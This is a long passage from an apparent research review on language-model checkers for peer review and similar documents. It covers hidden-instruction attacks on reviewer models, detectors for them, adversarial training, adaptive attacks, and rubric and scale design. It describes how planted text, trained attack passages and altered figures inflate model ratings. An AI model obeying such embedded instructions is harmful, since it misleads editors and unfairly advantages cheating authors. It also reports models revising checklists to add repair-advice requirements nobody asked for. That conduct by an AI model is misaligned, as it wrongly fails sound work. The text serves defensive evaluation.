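A commercial moderation service flagged nothing. Such services screen for harmful content, which doesn't include requests for good reviews. A language model asked to find manipulation flagged every paper, clean or not. Two trained classifiers missed every attack and flagged 35% and 12% of clean papers. These exact figures are doubtful, because Zhao and colleagues also report accuracies of 38.5% and 64.5% for the two classifiers. When two thirds of the papers contain attacks, a classifier that misses every attack can't exceed 33% accuracy.

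Zhao and colleagues propose a method that splits a paper into passages and searches for those closest in meaning to a list of known attacks. A second model then classifies each passage as an instruction to the reviewer or a discussion of one. The method found 92.9% of the attacks and flagged no clean papers. The team later compared this search with the language-model detector in several more tests.

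| Test | Search: attacks found / clean papers flagged | Language model: attacks found / clean papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 92.9% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| 17 real preprints with hidden instructions | 100% / 0% | 64.7% / 0% |
| 200 papers with reworded attacks | 100% / 5% | 95% / 0% |
| 100 papers with meaningless strings found by automated search | 95% / 2% | 75% / 8% |
| 30 clean papers about attacks on machine learning | none to find / 0% | none to find / 0% |

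The language-model detector went from flagging every clean paper to flagging almost none, and the study does not explain why. Its prompt in the main test may have been bad, so the 100% false-alarm rate is weak evidence against language-model detectors in general. On the reworded attacks, this detector arguably did better than the search. In the test with meaningless strings, it was prompted to look for unnatural sequences of characters, and it flagged equations, code and raw data as attacks. Such false alarms would presumably be more common at a mathematics journal than at a history journal.

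A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds tolerable, but its effect depends on how rare hidden instructions are. If a share *π* of manuscripts contains one, and the detector finds a share *d* of them and flags a share *a* of clean manuscripts, then

share of flags that are correct = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*a*)

Suppose 5 of 1,000 manuscripts contain a hidden instruction. A detector that finds all five and flags 5% of the rest will raise about 55 flags, of which about 50 are false. Automatically rejecting every flagged manuscript would punish about ten honest authors for each dishonest one. But if the detector quotes the passage that triggered each flag, an editor can settle most of them in a minute each.

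Papers that discuss attacks are an obvious source of false alarms. PaperGuard's detectors flagged none of the 30 it tested, but with so few papers, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%. The test was also easier than it sounds, because these papers had little reason to quote instructions addressed to a reviewer. They came from ICLR conferences between 2017 and 2023 and dealt with topics such as altered images and corrupted training data. Testing papers that print their attack texts in full, as the one by Zhou and colleagues does, would show whether detectors can recognise such texts as quotations.

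### Training the reviewer to ignore the text

A developer can train the reviewer to give the same review with or without planted text, instead of trying to detect the text. Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) did this in *SafeReview* with DeepReviewer-14B, an open model built for peer review. They trained a second model to write passages of 8 to 12 sentences that raised the reviewer's ratings. They then trained the reviewer to prefer its own review of the paper without the passage to its review of the paper with it. They repeated this for three rounds, with each model adapting to the other's latest version.

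The test used 1,286 papers submitted to ICLR 2024 and treated the conference's decisions as the correct verdicts.

| Reviewer | Papers | False passes | False fails | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Clean | 30.1% | 45.9% | 0.365 |
| SafeReview | Clean | 29.5% | 36.7% | 0.391 |
| Original | Attacked | 48.3% | 25.9% | 0.354 |
| Trained for one round | Attacked | 40.5% | 37.5% | 0.343 |
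| SafeReview | Attacked | 38.2% | 33.7% | 0.409 |

The attack raised the false-pass rate by 18 points, and SafeReview lowered it by 10. Against a larger attacking model, which raised the rate to 56.4%, SafeReview lowered it only to 45.3%. Most of the reduction in false passes came from the first round of training, though further rounds also helped. Unlike the warnings, the training did not harm the reviews of clean papers. A warning in the system prompt, tested for comparison, left the false-pass rate at 43.6%.

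SafeReview's decisions still changed on 17% to 30% of attacked papers, depending on the papers' quality. Papers just below the acceptance line were the most vulnerable, and their authors have the most to gain from cheating. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

Xin and colleagues also tested PromptGuard 2, a small trained filter. It reduced false passes to 10.6%, but false fails rose to 88.1%. They conclude that the filter can't tell injections from legitimate text, but the results don't support this, because every paper in the test contained an injection and any flagged paper received the lowest possible rating. A perfect detector would have failed every acceptable paper, for a false-fail rate of 100%. The 88.1% therefore results from rejecting flagged papers and doesn't measure how often the filter flags clean ones. If the experiment had deleted the flagged passages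 instead, as Zhou and colleagues did, the same filter might have produced far better results. The study also reports more rejections when the filter is less sensitive, which the filter alone can't explain.

A journal that rents its model cannot retrain it, but rented models need protection too. The attack texts written for DeepReviewer also worked on commercial models that were not used to train the attacker. On 300 papers, they raised the false-pass rate from 19.9% to 84.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 32.7% to 51.6% for GPT-5.4. Plain hidden instructions had little effect on GPT-5.4 in the experiments on conference papers, but its resistance did not fully extend to text from a trained attacker.

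### Comparing the text with the page

A reviewer model that reads only page images does not receive white text, and Zhou and colleagues say their attack does not reach such systems. But many commercial services give the model both the image and the extracted text, which includes the hidden words. The model could then notice the mismatch by comparing the two, but it may not do so.

*Beyond Imitation* gives an idea of how often a model notices hidden text unprompted. Its review system, running on Claude Sonnet 4, received 50 rejected papers with hidden text in both forms. It pointed out the manipulation in 8 of them, usually as a serious ethical violation and sometimes as an accident to clean up. The researchers attribute this partly to the mismatch between image and text and partly to the system's practice of reading the paper closely before reviewing it, but they did not test the two separately.

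The system's average score rose by only 0.26 points, the smallest change among the systems tested. But the changes had a standard deviation of 1.85, so large falls may have offset large rises. For example, if the 8 flagged papers had each lost 4 points, the other 42 would have had to gain an average of about 1.1 to produce a 0.26-point rise overall. The researchers say that the hidden text strongly influenced every system.

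Ordinary software could recognise the words in the page image, compare them with the extracted text, and pass on only what appears in both. This could be more reliable than leaving a model to notice the differences. Brazil's judicial council similarly recommends that courts keep invisible text out of the model's main input. Some legitimate files would cause false alarms, because they can contain descriptions of figures for blind readers, and text recognition makes mistakes in equations. None of these trials measured how many false alarms there would be.

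Attackers can also manipulate a checker through page images. Zhao and colleagues altered figures too slightly for a person to notice, which raised the total score by 9 to 14 points out of 80 on three small open models. Resizing and compressing the images reduced the gain to 7 to 10 points. An extracted-text comparison can't detect this attack because the altered figure contains no text.

### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates protection

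In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that marking and repetition kept attack success near 1% on a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95% of attacks succeeded once the team adapted them to the defence. The experiments tested agents using tools, but attacks can equally be adapted to a checker's defences.

A fixed set contains attacks that someone wrote before the defence existed. The test measures how the defence does against the average of them, while a real attacker needs only one text that works and can discard the rest. If each new wording had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of *k* wordings succeeds would be

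1 − 0.99^*k*

A defence can have an attack success rate of 1% on a fixed test set and 95% against an attacker who keeps trying new wordings. If each wording had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 63% for 100 wordings and 95% for 300. Real attempts are not independent, because variations on a blocked phrase tend to fail together, but an attacker who learns from each failure needs fewer attempts than one who guesses.

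Developers widen the gap when they improve a defence using the same attacks they later test it on. Zhou and colleagues' list of suspicious phrases is a clear example. PaperGuard's reworded attacks are a better test because the researchers deliberately made them unlike the known ones, but nobody revised them after seeing what the detector caught.

An author can't query a journal's own checker hundreds of times, which gives real defences some protection that the adaptive tests leave out. The author has to practise on another model, and the results transfer unevenly. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, instructions refined on GPT-5 raised DeepSeek-V3's ratings by 2.72 points, while those refined on DeepSeek-V3 raised GPT-5's by only 0.15. Keeping the model and prompt secret therefore helps, though not dependably. Practice is also inexpensive, since nine trial GPT-5 reviews of a paper cost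 about 40 cents at the prices Zhou and colleagues give.

A journal can test its own defence the same way for a similar sum. Someone who knows the defence, or a model told how it works, writes an instruction, checks whether the detector caught it and how the score changed, and tries again. The test should count verdicts as well as detections and include clean manuscripts from the journal's own field. The journal would have to repeat it whenever the model or prompt changes.

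Fixed tests are useful because many real attackers don't try to adapt. The hidden instructions in the known preprints mostly use stock phrases, and PaperGuard's search found all 17 that it examined. A detector that stops only familiar attacks will catch authors who copied their instruction, though it will miss a careful one.

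## Experiments on how the criteria are written

A checker can reject nearly every sound document if its criteria are too demanding, even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. In the security-report experiment by Asgari and colleagues, only 5.6% of correct reports passed one model-drafted checklist. To find the cause, the team kept the reports the same and varied the criteria, their format and the judge.

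### Checks that ask for more than the task

The team invented 12 cloud computing environments, each with two planted security weaknesses and some minor gaps that a report could leave out. The main comparison used 24 correct reports and 48 flawed ones. A flawed report missed a weakness, described one that didn't exist, put one in the wrong place or exaggerated its consequences. The checker, a Claude model, received a full inventory of the environment, a report and a list of yes/no checks. The report passed only if every answer was yes.

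In one environment, payroll files were open to the public and their access log was off. The team's six checks covered those two facts and the likely errors. Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the inventory but none of the reports, wrote 12 checks. Its checks also required a recommendation to close the public access and a note about logging on a second account, neither of which appeared in the correct reports.

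| Criteria | Correct reports passed as a checklist | As one paragraph | With each check scored 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hand-written checks | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Twelve model-written checks | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

Both checklists caught every flawed report in all three formats. The judge in the table is Claude Sonnet 5.5. With Haiku 5.5 or Opus 5.5, the pass rates for correct reports stayed between 95.8% and 100% for the hand-written checklist and between 0% and 4.2% for the model-written one. The judges differed widely only on a general five-point scale where a report needed full marks to pass.

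The number of checks mattered less than what they required. Using six hand-written checks instead of two raised the share of flawed reports caught from 52.1% to 100%, without failing any more correct reports. But only 20.8% of correct reports passed the first four model-written checks, and only 2.1% passed the first eight.

Without a checklist, every judge passed every correct report, but Opus also passed 75.0% of the reports that missed a weakness, Haiku passed 83.3% and Sonnet passed 100%. The judges had to decide only whether the report was correct, and their prompt did not mention completeness.

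The comparison gives the hand-written checks an advantage, because their writers also planted the flaws and decided what a correct report could leave out. Opus was asked for checks to decide whether a report was correct, but it had to guess which omissions were acceptable, and a security auditor could reasonably expect a report to recommend a repair. The low pass rate therefore shows that Opus guessed a stricter standard than the team's, not that its checks were bad. If a journal asks a model to draft criteria for "sound methods", the model must also guess which omissions the journal would accept.

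Other work finds that people write better criteria than models do. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a test on 1,147 difficult comparisons in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. In *RubricBench* (2026), 17.9% of model-written criteria were of low necessity, compared with 10.1% of human ones. One of its examples is a request that could not be fully carried out. The human rubric rewarded an answer that admitted this, while the model's rubric failed that answer for missing code and passed one that only looked complete.

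### Ten nearly perfect checks

Under an all-must-pass rule, small errors add up. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of sound documents, and the errors are independent, the share that passes is

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of sound documents and their errors are independent, only about 60% of sound documents pass the whole list, even though no single check looks faulty. The pass rate would be 95% if all ten checks failed the same documents, and 50% if no two checks failed the same document. In the security experiment, multiplying the checks' individual pass rates within each environment predicted the actual pass rate to within two percentage points.

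Asgari and colleagues repeated the test on two public datasets with human labels. SummEdits contains summaries of conversations, and RAGTruth contains answers and news summaries that should rely only on the supplied sources. Opus wrote ten general checks for each dataset, in order of importance.

| Criteria | SummEdits: sound passed / flawed caught | RAGTruth: sound passed / flawed caught |
|---|---|---|
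| No checklist | 91.1% / 76.0% | 80.6% / 88.1% |
| First 3 checks | 86.3% / 77.4% | 77.5% / 92.5% |
| First 6 checks | 79.5% / 80.8% | 55.6% / 96.2% |
| All 10 checks | 76.7% / 83.6% | 41.2% / 95.0% |

On RAGTruth, increasing the number of checks from three to ten cut the pass rate for sound responses from 77.5% to 41.2%, while the share of flawed responses caught rose by only 2.5 percentage points. One check prohibited conclusions beyond what the source directly supports, and about half of the sound answers to questions failed it. One of these answers said that Oracle had two chief executives because its founder had stepped down, which was a fair reading of the passages.

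The format of the checks affected the results. When the judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75.0% of sound responses. It could then overlook one doubtful inference in an otherwise faithful answer that would fail under the all-must-pass rule.

A rule that allows one failed check has a similar effect. On a larger set of 108 security reports, it raised the pass rate of correct reports from 5.6% to 69.4% without changing the model's answers. A model had already reworded the checks in three rounds, but the rate had stayed at 5.6%. For the ten imaginary checks, the rule would raise the pass rate from 60% to 91%.

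But tolerating one failed check also lets through any flawed document that only one check catches. In the payroll environment, the hand-written list caught five of six flawed reports, but four of those failed only one check, so the rule would have caught just one. The rule therefore suits lists whose checks overlap, and a journal could exempt essential requirements such as ethics approval from it.

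### Dividing the blame for a false fail

To repair a checklist, its owner needs to know which checks cause the false fails. Counting each check's failures is misleading when several checks fail the same document. Asgari and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among those who contributed to it. When a document must pass every check and *k* checks fail it, this method attributes 1/*k* of the outcome to each of them.

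If someone adds the checks to an empty list in random order, the document fails as soon as the first of those *k* checks is added, and each of the *k* is equally likely to be first.

After a model revised the payroll checklist, three checks failed all three correct reports. The checks required reports to recommend closing the public access, mention logging on both accounts, and mention at least one minor gap.

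| Check | Blame per report | Blame over three reports |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 1/3 | 1 |
| Logging on both accounts | 1/3 | 1 |
| Minor gap | 1/3 | 1 |

The total blame is three, the number of correct reports that failed, whereas a simple count would give nine failures. Deleting any one check would save none of these reports, because the other two checks would still fail them. If a fourth correct report failed only for lacking a recommendation, the recommendation check's blame would rise to 2, and deleting that check would save the fourth report.

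Dividing the flawed documents in the same way shows which checks are useful. If only one check fails a flawed document, that check has a unique catch, and deleting the check would let the document pass. The method needs only one pass-or-fail label per document, but the shares change whenever the list of checks changes. A check also gets no credit if none of the labelled documents contain the flaw it is meant to catch.

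### What happens when a model revises the checklist

Asgari and colleagues had a model review criteria for ambiguity and gaps over four rounds. They started from two lists, the hand-written one and a model's draft that Opus had revised once after seeing 36 reports labelled pass or fail. Revising the draft with these labels had raised its pass rate for correct reports from 5.6% to 83.3%, or to 75% in the eight environments from which Opus had seen no labelled reports.

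The labels had also led Opus to add an open-ended check on whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. To test this check, the team added a weakness outside the planted scenario to each inventory and counted how often the list caught a report that omitted the added weakness.

| Reviser | Correct reports passed, hand-written list (97.2% at the start) | Unplanned omissions caught, label-taught list (100% at the start) |
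|---|---|---|
| Opus, two runs | 5.6% and 11.1% | 25.0% and 8.3% |
| Haiku | 5.6% | 66.7% |
| Sonnet | 63.9% | 25.0% |
| Opus, number of checks fixed | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| Opus, only deleting or merging | 100% | 100% |

In each of Opus's runs on the hand-written list, the number of checks requiring advice on repairs rose from one to 13, although such advice was not part of the task. In the other list, Opus removed the open-ended check in nearly every environment, calling it "vague" in one of its notes. The check was vague, but no other check could catch a weakness its author had not foreseen. Sonnet replaced it with a closed list of expected items, and Haiku sometimes wrote the expected answer into the question.

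Across all the revisions, the models deleted 186 checks, including 78 that had caught something no other check caught. Only two of the deleted checks had contributed to wrongly failing a report. Having a model test its own criteria didn't help either. It wrote 72 test reports, each with an intended verdict, and a judge agreed with at least 71 of the verdicts in every round, but the checklist passed only 5.6% of the real correct reports. The tests contained the same unstated requirements as the checks.

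The human-labelled data showed the same drift. Using labels had raised RAGTruth's pass rate for sound responses from 42.9% to 71.4%, but one round of self-review lowered it to 46.4%. The reviser removed an exemption for minor slips on the grounds that a misquoted detail is still unfaithful. This standard is defensible but stricter than the one the human annotators had used.

Restricting the reviser to deletions and mergers did no harm on the security reports, but on SummEdits merged checks became longer and the pass rate for sound summaries fell from 78.4% to 70.6%. The team also tried accepting or rejecting each change separately. The strictest version blocked new checks that failed a report labelled correct, retained every check that caught something no other check did, and prevented changes to checks that people had written or that came from labels. This version kept nine of ten drifting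 lists within five points of their starting quality.

A simpler test, which rejected a whole revision if it did worse on the 36 labelled reports, restored nine of the ten lists to their starting point. It accepted a revision that changed no verdict on those reports but cut the pass rate for correct reports elsewhere from 95.8% to 70.8%. Leaving the lists unrevised would have protected all ten, so these results are mostly evidence of preventing harm. The one clear gain was on RAGTruth, where a version without the freeze passed 85.7% of sound responses, up from 71.4%, and caught 92.9% of flawed ones, up from 89.3%.

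### Errors on a single clear requirement

The three Claude judges agreed on 97% to 98% of the individual checks on the security reports, which were only a paragraph long. Peng, Qi and colleagues found in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (June 2026) that the choice of judge matters more for long documents and for judges from different developers. They had people label 2,458 cases, each pairing one requirement with a research report or the record of a coding agent's work. The reports averaged 7,100 tokens and the coding records 49,400.

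The table gives balanced accuracy for five of the 18 models.

| Judge | Research reports | Format requirements in reports | Logic requirements in reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 95.6% | 95.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 93.6% | 91.2% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 95.1% | 86.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 91.7% | 83.9% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 49.7% | 53.4% | 61.7% |

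The best models came close to the human annotators, who averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding records. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the correct labels came from the same annotators and were rechecked only where they disagreed.

These rates are less reassuring when a report must pass a whole checklist. If Gemini's 5.3% error rate applied equally to met and unmet requirements, and its errors were independent, a report that met ten requirements would pass all ten only 58% of the time. At GPT-5.4's error rate, it would pass all ten 41% of the time.

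Most errors were of two kinds. In partial satisfaction, the judge accepts evidence for part of a requirement as enough, as the checkers did in the reward experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. For instance, one answer had to stay within 2019 to 2023. Gemini passed it because the answer stated that period, but missed the older evidence the answer contained. In requirement expansion, the judge adds a condition to the requirement. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described a software filter because the answer did not call the filter a necessary safeguard.

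The three leading models mostly made different mistakes. On reports, the errors of any two overlapped by only 16.1% on average, so a second model might catch many of the first one's errors. Taking three to five votes from the same model helped less, raising accuracy on reports by at most about one point, because repetition cannot correct an error that a model makes consistently.

A stricter prompt changed accuracy on reports by between −4.0 and +1.0 points across six models. Giving the checker several requirements in one call had small, mixed effects on reports, but on coding records every model tested lost accuracy, often ten points or more, when given four or five requirements at once. A checker reading a very long file should therefore handle requirements one at a time.

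Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original requirements as ambiguous or impossible to verify. The error rates they report therefore apply to requirements with a clear answer, and they would probably have removed a journal's criterion of "novelty".

### Repairing criteria that apply to many documents

Most journals use the same criteria for every submission. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, May 2026), a study from Amazon, tested ways to improve such reusable criteria. A model compared pairs of answers that people had ranked, identified the qualities that distinguished them, and merged these into about 20 criteria. The team then fixed two weaknesses separately.

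The first repair was meant to improve agreement with human preferences. Some qualities, such as length, distinguished many pairs of answers but favoured the one people preferred only about half the time. Selecting criteria that usually favoured the preferred answer raised the judges' accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. This only undid the harm done by the original list, since judges with no criteria did just as well. In the five combinations of judge and prompt with a usable comparison, judges averaged 68.7% with no criteria and 68.5% with the repaired ones.

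The second repair made the criteria harder to exploit. One model wrote answers meant to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose, a judge scored them out of ten, and another model checked whether the high-scoring answers were exploits. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while a measure of agreement between judges fell only slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519. Allowing agreement to fall further, to 0.488, lowered the exploit rate to 29.9%. These rates are approximate because, in a small sample, people confirmed only 16 of the 22 exploits that the checking model had flagged.

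The team used seven kinds of edit to the criteria. One replaces an abstract quality with something observable, so that "good reasoning" becomes stating assumptions and deriving each step. Another adds an instruction not to reward a known exploit, such as citing papers without discussing them. A third limits the total score when an essential part fails, so that good style can't make up for a false claim. The edits against exploits did not improve agreement with human preferences, so a journal would have to test resistance to exploits and agreement with human preferences separately.

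*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) studied edits to the criteria used to score essays and instruction-following. Adding representative examples and context brought human and model scores closer together. More complex rubrics and conservative ways of combining scores tended to move them apart.

### Resolving a case or settling it by decree

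Even clear criteria may not determine a verdict. For example, one manuscript may be more original and another have stronger evidence, with no rule for which matters more. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested six open models on 1,345 conflicts of this kind. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models chose a winner that the rubric did not support in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. They often favored the answer that was better on most criteria, although the rubric had no such rule. All six were correct when one answer was better on every criterion or the two were equal.

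An editor can add weights to the criteria so that the verdict follows from them. Weights select one of several defensible verdicts without showing that the others were mistaken, as do score caps, majority votes and rules about how many checks may fail. This may be exactly what a journal needs, but *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* found that a verdict can follow correctly from a rubric and still differ from that of the person it was meant to represent.

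Resolving a case requires information that rules out all but one verdict. For example, a checker can apply a requirement to use the most up-to-date information once the task specifies a date, and an author can supply a missing dropout count. Labelled examples can also resolve a case when they reveal a standard that people already share, as they did for the optional advice in the security reports. But if the labellers disagree, giving each document a single label only imposes the majority's choice.

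Rewording a rule can clarify it or change its meaning. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), small edits to five rules reduced disagreement among model interpreters to nearly zero. But one edit turned a ban on promoting something into a duty to oppose it, so a neutral answer that satisfied the old rule would break the new one. Most annotators had seen no substantial change of meaning in the chosen edits. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that an edit has clarified the rule's intended meaning.

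Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention the classic question of whether a park's ban on vehicles covers ambulances. Adding "including ambulances" would make every checker agree, but only the people responsible for the rule can say whether they intended that. Different checkers can also read the same rule differently. Dong and colleagues cite a study in which different models applying the same broad principles agreed only 73% of the time.

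A journal can find out whether new wording has resolved an ambiguity or made a policy choice by returning the disputed manuscripts to the original raters with that wording. It should ask which verdicts they find reasonable and whether the wording still expresses the criterion's original purpose. If they now accept only one verdict and say the purpose is unchanged, the edit has probably resolved the ambiguity. If they follow the new rule but still find the other verdict reasonable, the editors have made a policy choice and should record it as one.

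## Experiments on scales, verdict order and the option to abstain

A checker can reach different verdicts under the same criteria depending on the form its answer must take. Its developer decides whether it returns a label or a score, whether it writes its reasons before or after the verdict, and whether it may abstain. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, these choices often changed overall accuracy very little but changed which errors a checker made, especially in ambiguous cases.

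### Four scales and ten models

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026) compared ten models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3. The models first rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. Between 10 and 15 people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7, and their average rating served as the correct score.

The researchers tested each model with four scales and three prompts: a bare instruction, a short prompt with examples, and a long one that described every level of the scale. This made 120 combinations of model, scale and prompt for each task. They converted all scores to a 1-to-7 range. The table gives the average size of the bias, which is the gap between a combination's mean score and the human mean.

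| Scale | Bias, sentiment | Bias, toxicity | Error per sentence, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1, with decimals | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

Most combinations came close to the human ratings. But with the same model and prompt, changing the scale shifted the toxicity bias by as much as 0.93 points. Without the scale from −3 to 3, the largest shift was 0.29. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that models treat zero as "neutral". A sentence about the weather should get −3, the lowest toxicity score, but a model that gives it 0 for being neutral has in effect rated it 4 out of 7. The same scale did no harm when models rated sentiment, which does have a neutral midpoint. Long prompts that described each level reduced the problem. A journal that scores the severity of a manuscript's flaws should therefore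 avoid a scale centred on zero.

The two finer scales had slightly smaller errors, but rounding may account for much of the difference. For example, a judge limited to whole numbers cannot match a human average of 3.4.

The scale and prompt also affected which model agreed most closely with people. GLM-5.3 ranked first in four of the twelve toxicity set-ups and ninth in two others. The models' results were close together, so a small shift could change their ranking. Averaging three judges that used different models lowered the bias by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity.

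### Similar accuracy, different errors

For a second task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer them. The ten judges saw each question with Gemini's answer and the correct solution, and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers varied the prompt and the reasoning effort, which gave 60 combinations. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and never fell below 92.7%.

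They also measured leniency, the share of a judge's errors that are false passes. It fell from 81.3% with the bare prompt to 52.4% with the long one, while accuracy hardly changed. Either fewer false passes or more false fails can lower leniency, and the published error totals show that both happened. Each row below covers 12,000 verdicts.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Leniency | False passes | False fails |
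|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 96.6% | 81.3% | 330 | 76 |
| Short, with examples | 96.8% | 73.3% | 283 | 103 |
| Long | 96.0% | 52.4% | 249 | 226 |

The long prompt prevented 81 false passes and added 150 false fails. Besides adding detail, it required judges to check the reasoning behind a matching answer and to fail any answer with a critical error, so some of the added false fails may come from a stricter standard, as with the model-written security checks.

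Lower reasoning effort changed accuracy by 0.1 points and leniency by 2.3. The choice of model mattered much more. False passes made up 97% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors and 41% of GPT-5.6 Terra's. Gemini was grading answers from another Google model, which may have made it more lenient.

For 553 of the 600 items, at least 90% of the 60 combinations agreed, and the researchers took the majority verdict as correct. Accuracy on these items is less informative than it looks, because a mistake that nearly all the judges shared would count as a correct verdict. The researchers settled the other 47 items, which they call ambiguous, by hand.

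Those 47 items produced 1,004 of the 1,267 errors, and 78.2% of the errors on them were false passes. Average accuracy on these items was 64.4%, ranging from 33.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 81.4% for gpt-oss 120b. The long prompt raised accuracy on them from 61.8% to 66.3%, cutting false passes from 297 to 229 and raising false fails only from 62 to 87. Most of the false fails it added were on the 124 items with high but not unanimous agreement, where they rose from 14 to 139. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra produced over half of those 139.

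Changing only the model reversed 36.5% of verdicts on ambiguous items, compared with 17.5% for changing only the prompt and 13.5% for changing only the reasoning effort. If the 13.5% is mostly ordinary variation between runs, the prompt accounts for only about four percentage points. Some verdicts counted as errors on these items may also be defensible, since an ambiguous item can support more than one verdict.

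### How many levels a judge uses

In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the extra precision of a 100-point scale over a five-point one judges use. Three judges scored 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts in several formats. On the 100-point scale, they used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values, and between 75% and 99.6% of their scores were multiples of five.

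Counting the values still overstates the precision, because a value used once counts as much as one used thousands of times. The team therefore calculated how many equally used levels would produce the same number of ties. If *pᵢ* is the share of documents that receive score *i*,

effective levels = 1 / Σ *pᵢ*²

The sum of the squared shares is the probability that two randomly chosen documents have the same score. Suppose a checker gives 80 to half of a journal's manuscripts, 70 to 30% of them, and 60 and 90 to 10% each. The sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.36, so the four scores are equivalent to 1/0.36, or about 2.8, equally used levels.

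The 100-point scale had between 7.0 and 9.9 effective levels by this measure, depending on the judge, and a five-point scale had between 3.3 and 4.2. The 100-point scale had 9 to 12 by a related measure that gives more weight to rare scores. It was therefore two to three times as precise as the five-point scale, although it has twenty times as many levels.

This affects a journal's choice of pass mark. If nearly all scores are multiples of five, raising the pass mark from 71 to 75 changes almost nothing, but raising it from 75 to 76 fails every manuscript that scored exactly 75.

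Ties matter most when a checker has to choose the best documents. In experiments by Gondara and colleagues, each prompt had about four answers. At least two answers tied for the top score in 77% to 78% of cases with a pass-or-fail verdict, and in 40% to 47% with a 100-point scale. Scores on the 100-point scale also agreed best with reference scores from GPT-4, but the study had no human scores for comparison.

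Kendall's τ_b, a common measure of agreement, hides these ties. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, and a judge passes A and B but fails C. The judge orders two of the three pairs correctly and ties the third. Kendall's τₐ, which divides by all three pairs, gives 2/3. τ_b, which adjusts for ties, gives 0.82, although someone relying on this judge would pick A only half the time. By τ_b, pass-or-fail was the best format for two of the three judges.

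When the team fine-tuned small models on the answers selected with each format, no format was reliably better than another. Coarse scores lose information, but this does not always affect the final result.

### Reading the score from token probabilities

Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A developer with access to these probabilities can calculate an average score instead of taking the one the model writes:

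score = Σ *n* × *p*(*n*)

Here *p*(*n*) is the probability that the checker writes the score *n*. Suppose the probabilities of a 6, 7 and 8 are 10%, 60% and 30% for one manuscript, and 30%, 60% and 10% for another. The checker would most likely write 7 for both, but their average scores, weighted by probability, are 7.2 and 6.8.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, first measured how unreliable written scores were by having 12 models, all now old, score the same answers ten times with some randomness in the output. Even the most stable models gave their most common score for an answer only 70% to 80% of the time.

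Ties were also frequent. Llama 3 70B scored pairs of answers in which GPT-4 had preferred one answer to the other. It gave both answers the same score in 42.5% of pairs on a five-point scale and in 27.1% on a ten-point scale. With the ten-point scale, the share of pairs it ranked in the right order rose by 11.1 percentage points and the share it ranked in the wrong order rose by 4.3, so most of the added distinctions were correct.

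Probability-weighted scores are the same every time for a given input and rarely tie. In picking the better of two answers, they matched or beat written scores for most models and raised average accuracy by up to five percentage points. In matching the ratings that people or GPT-4 gave to single answers, they did about as well as written scores on a ten-point scale, with correlations near 0.6 for the strongest models.

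Girrbach and colleagues also asked models whether an answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. This worked well for choosing between two answers but much less well for rating a single answer, because most probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

An average can also hide ambiguity, because a checker that is sure of a 5 and one that is split evenly between 1 and 9 both average 5. An editor looking for doubtful cases therefore needs the whole distribution. The method also requires the model to write the score first, so it can't write an explanation before scoring.

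### Graded credit and the order of verdict and reason

A language model writes from left to right, so a reason can influence a verdict only if it comes first. Many developers ask for the reason first, hoping for a more considered verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested the effect of the order directly. Two fairly small judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met individual criteria. The majority verdict of three stronger models was treated as correct. Two models supplied the answers, making eight combinations of judge, subject and answering model.

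| Output | Main results over eight settings |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | Most repeatable from run to run |
| Verdict, then reason | Most accurate in five; least affected by stricter or looser instructions in seven |
| Reason, then verdict | Reason supported the verdict less often than in the reverse order in seven |

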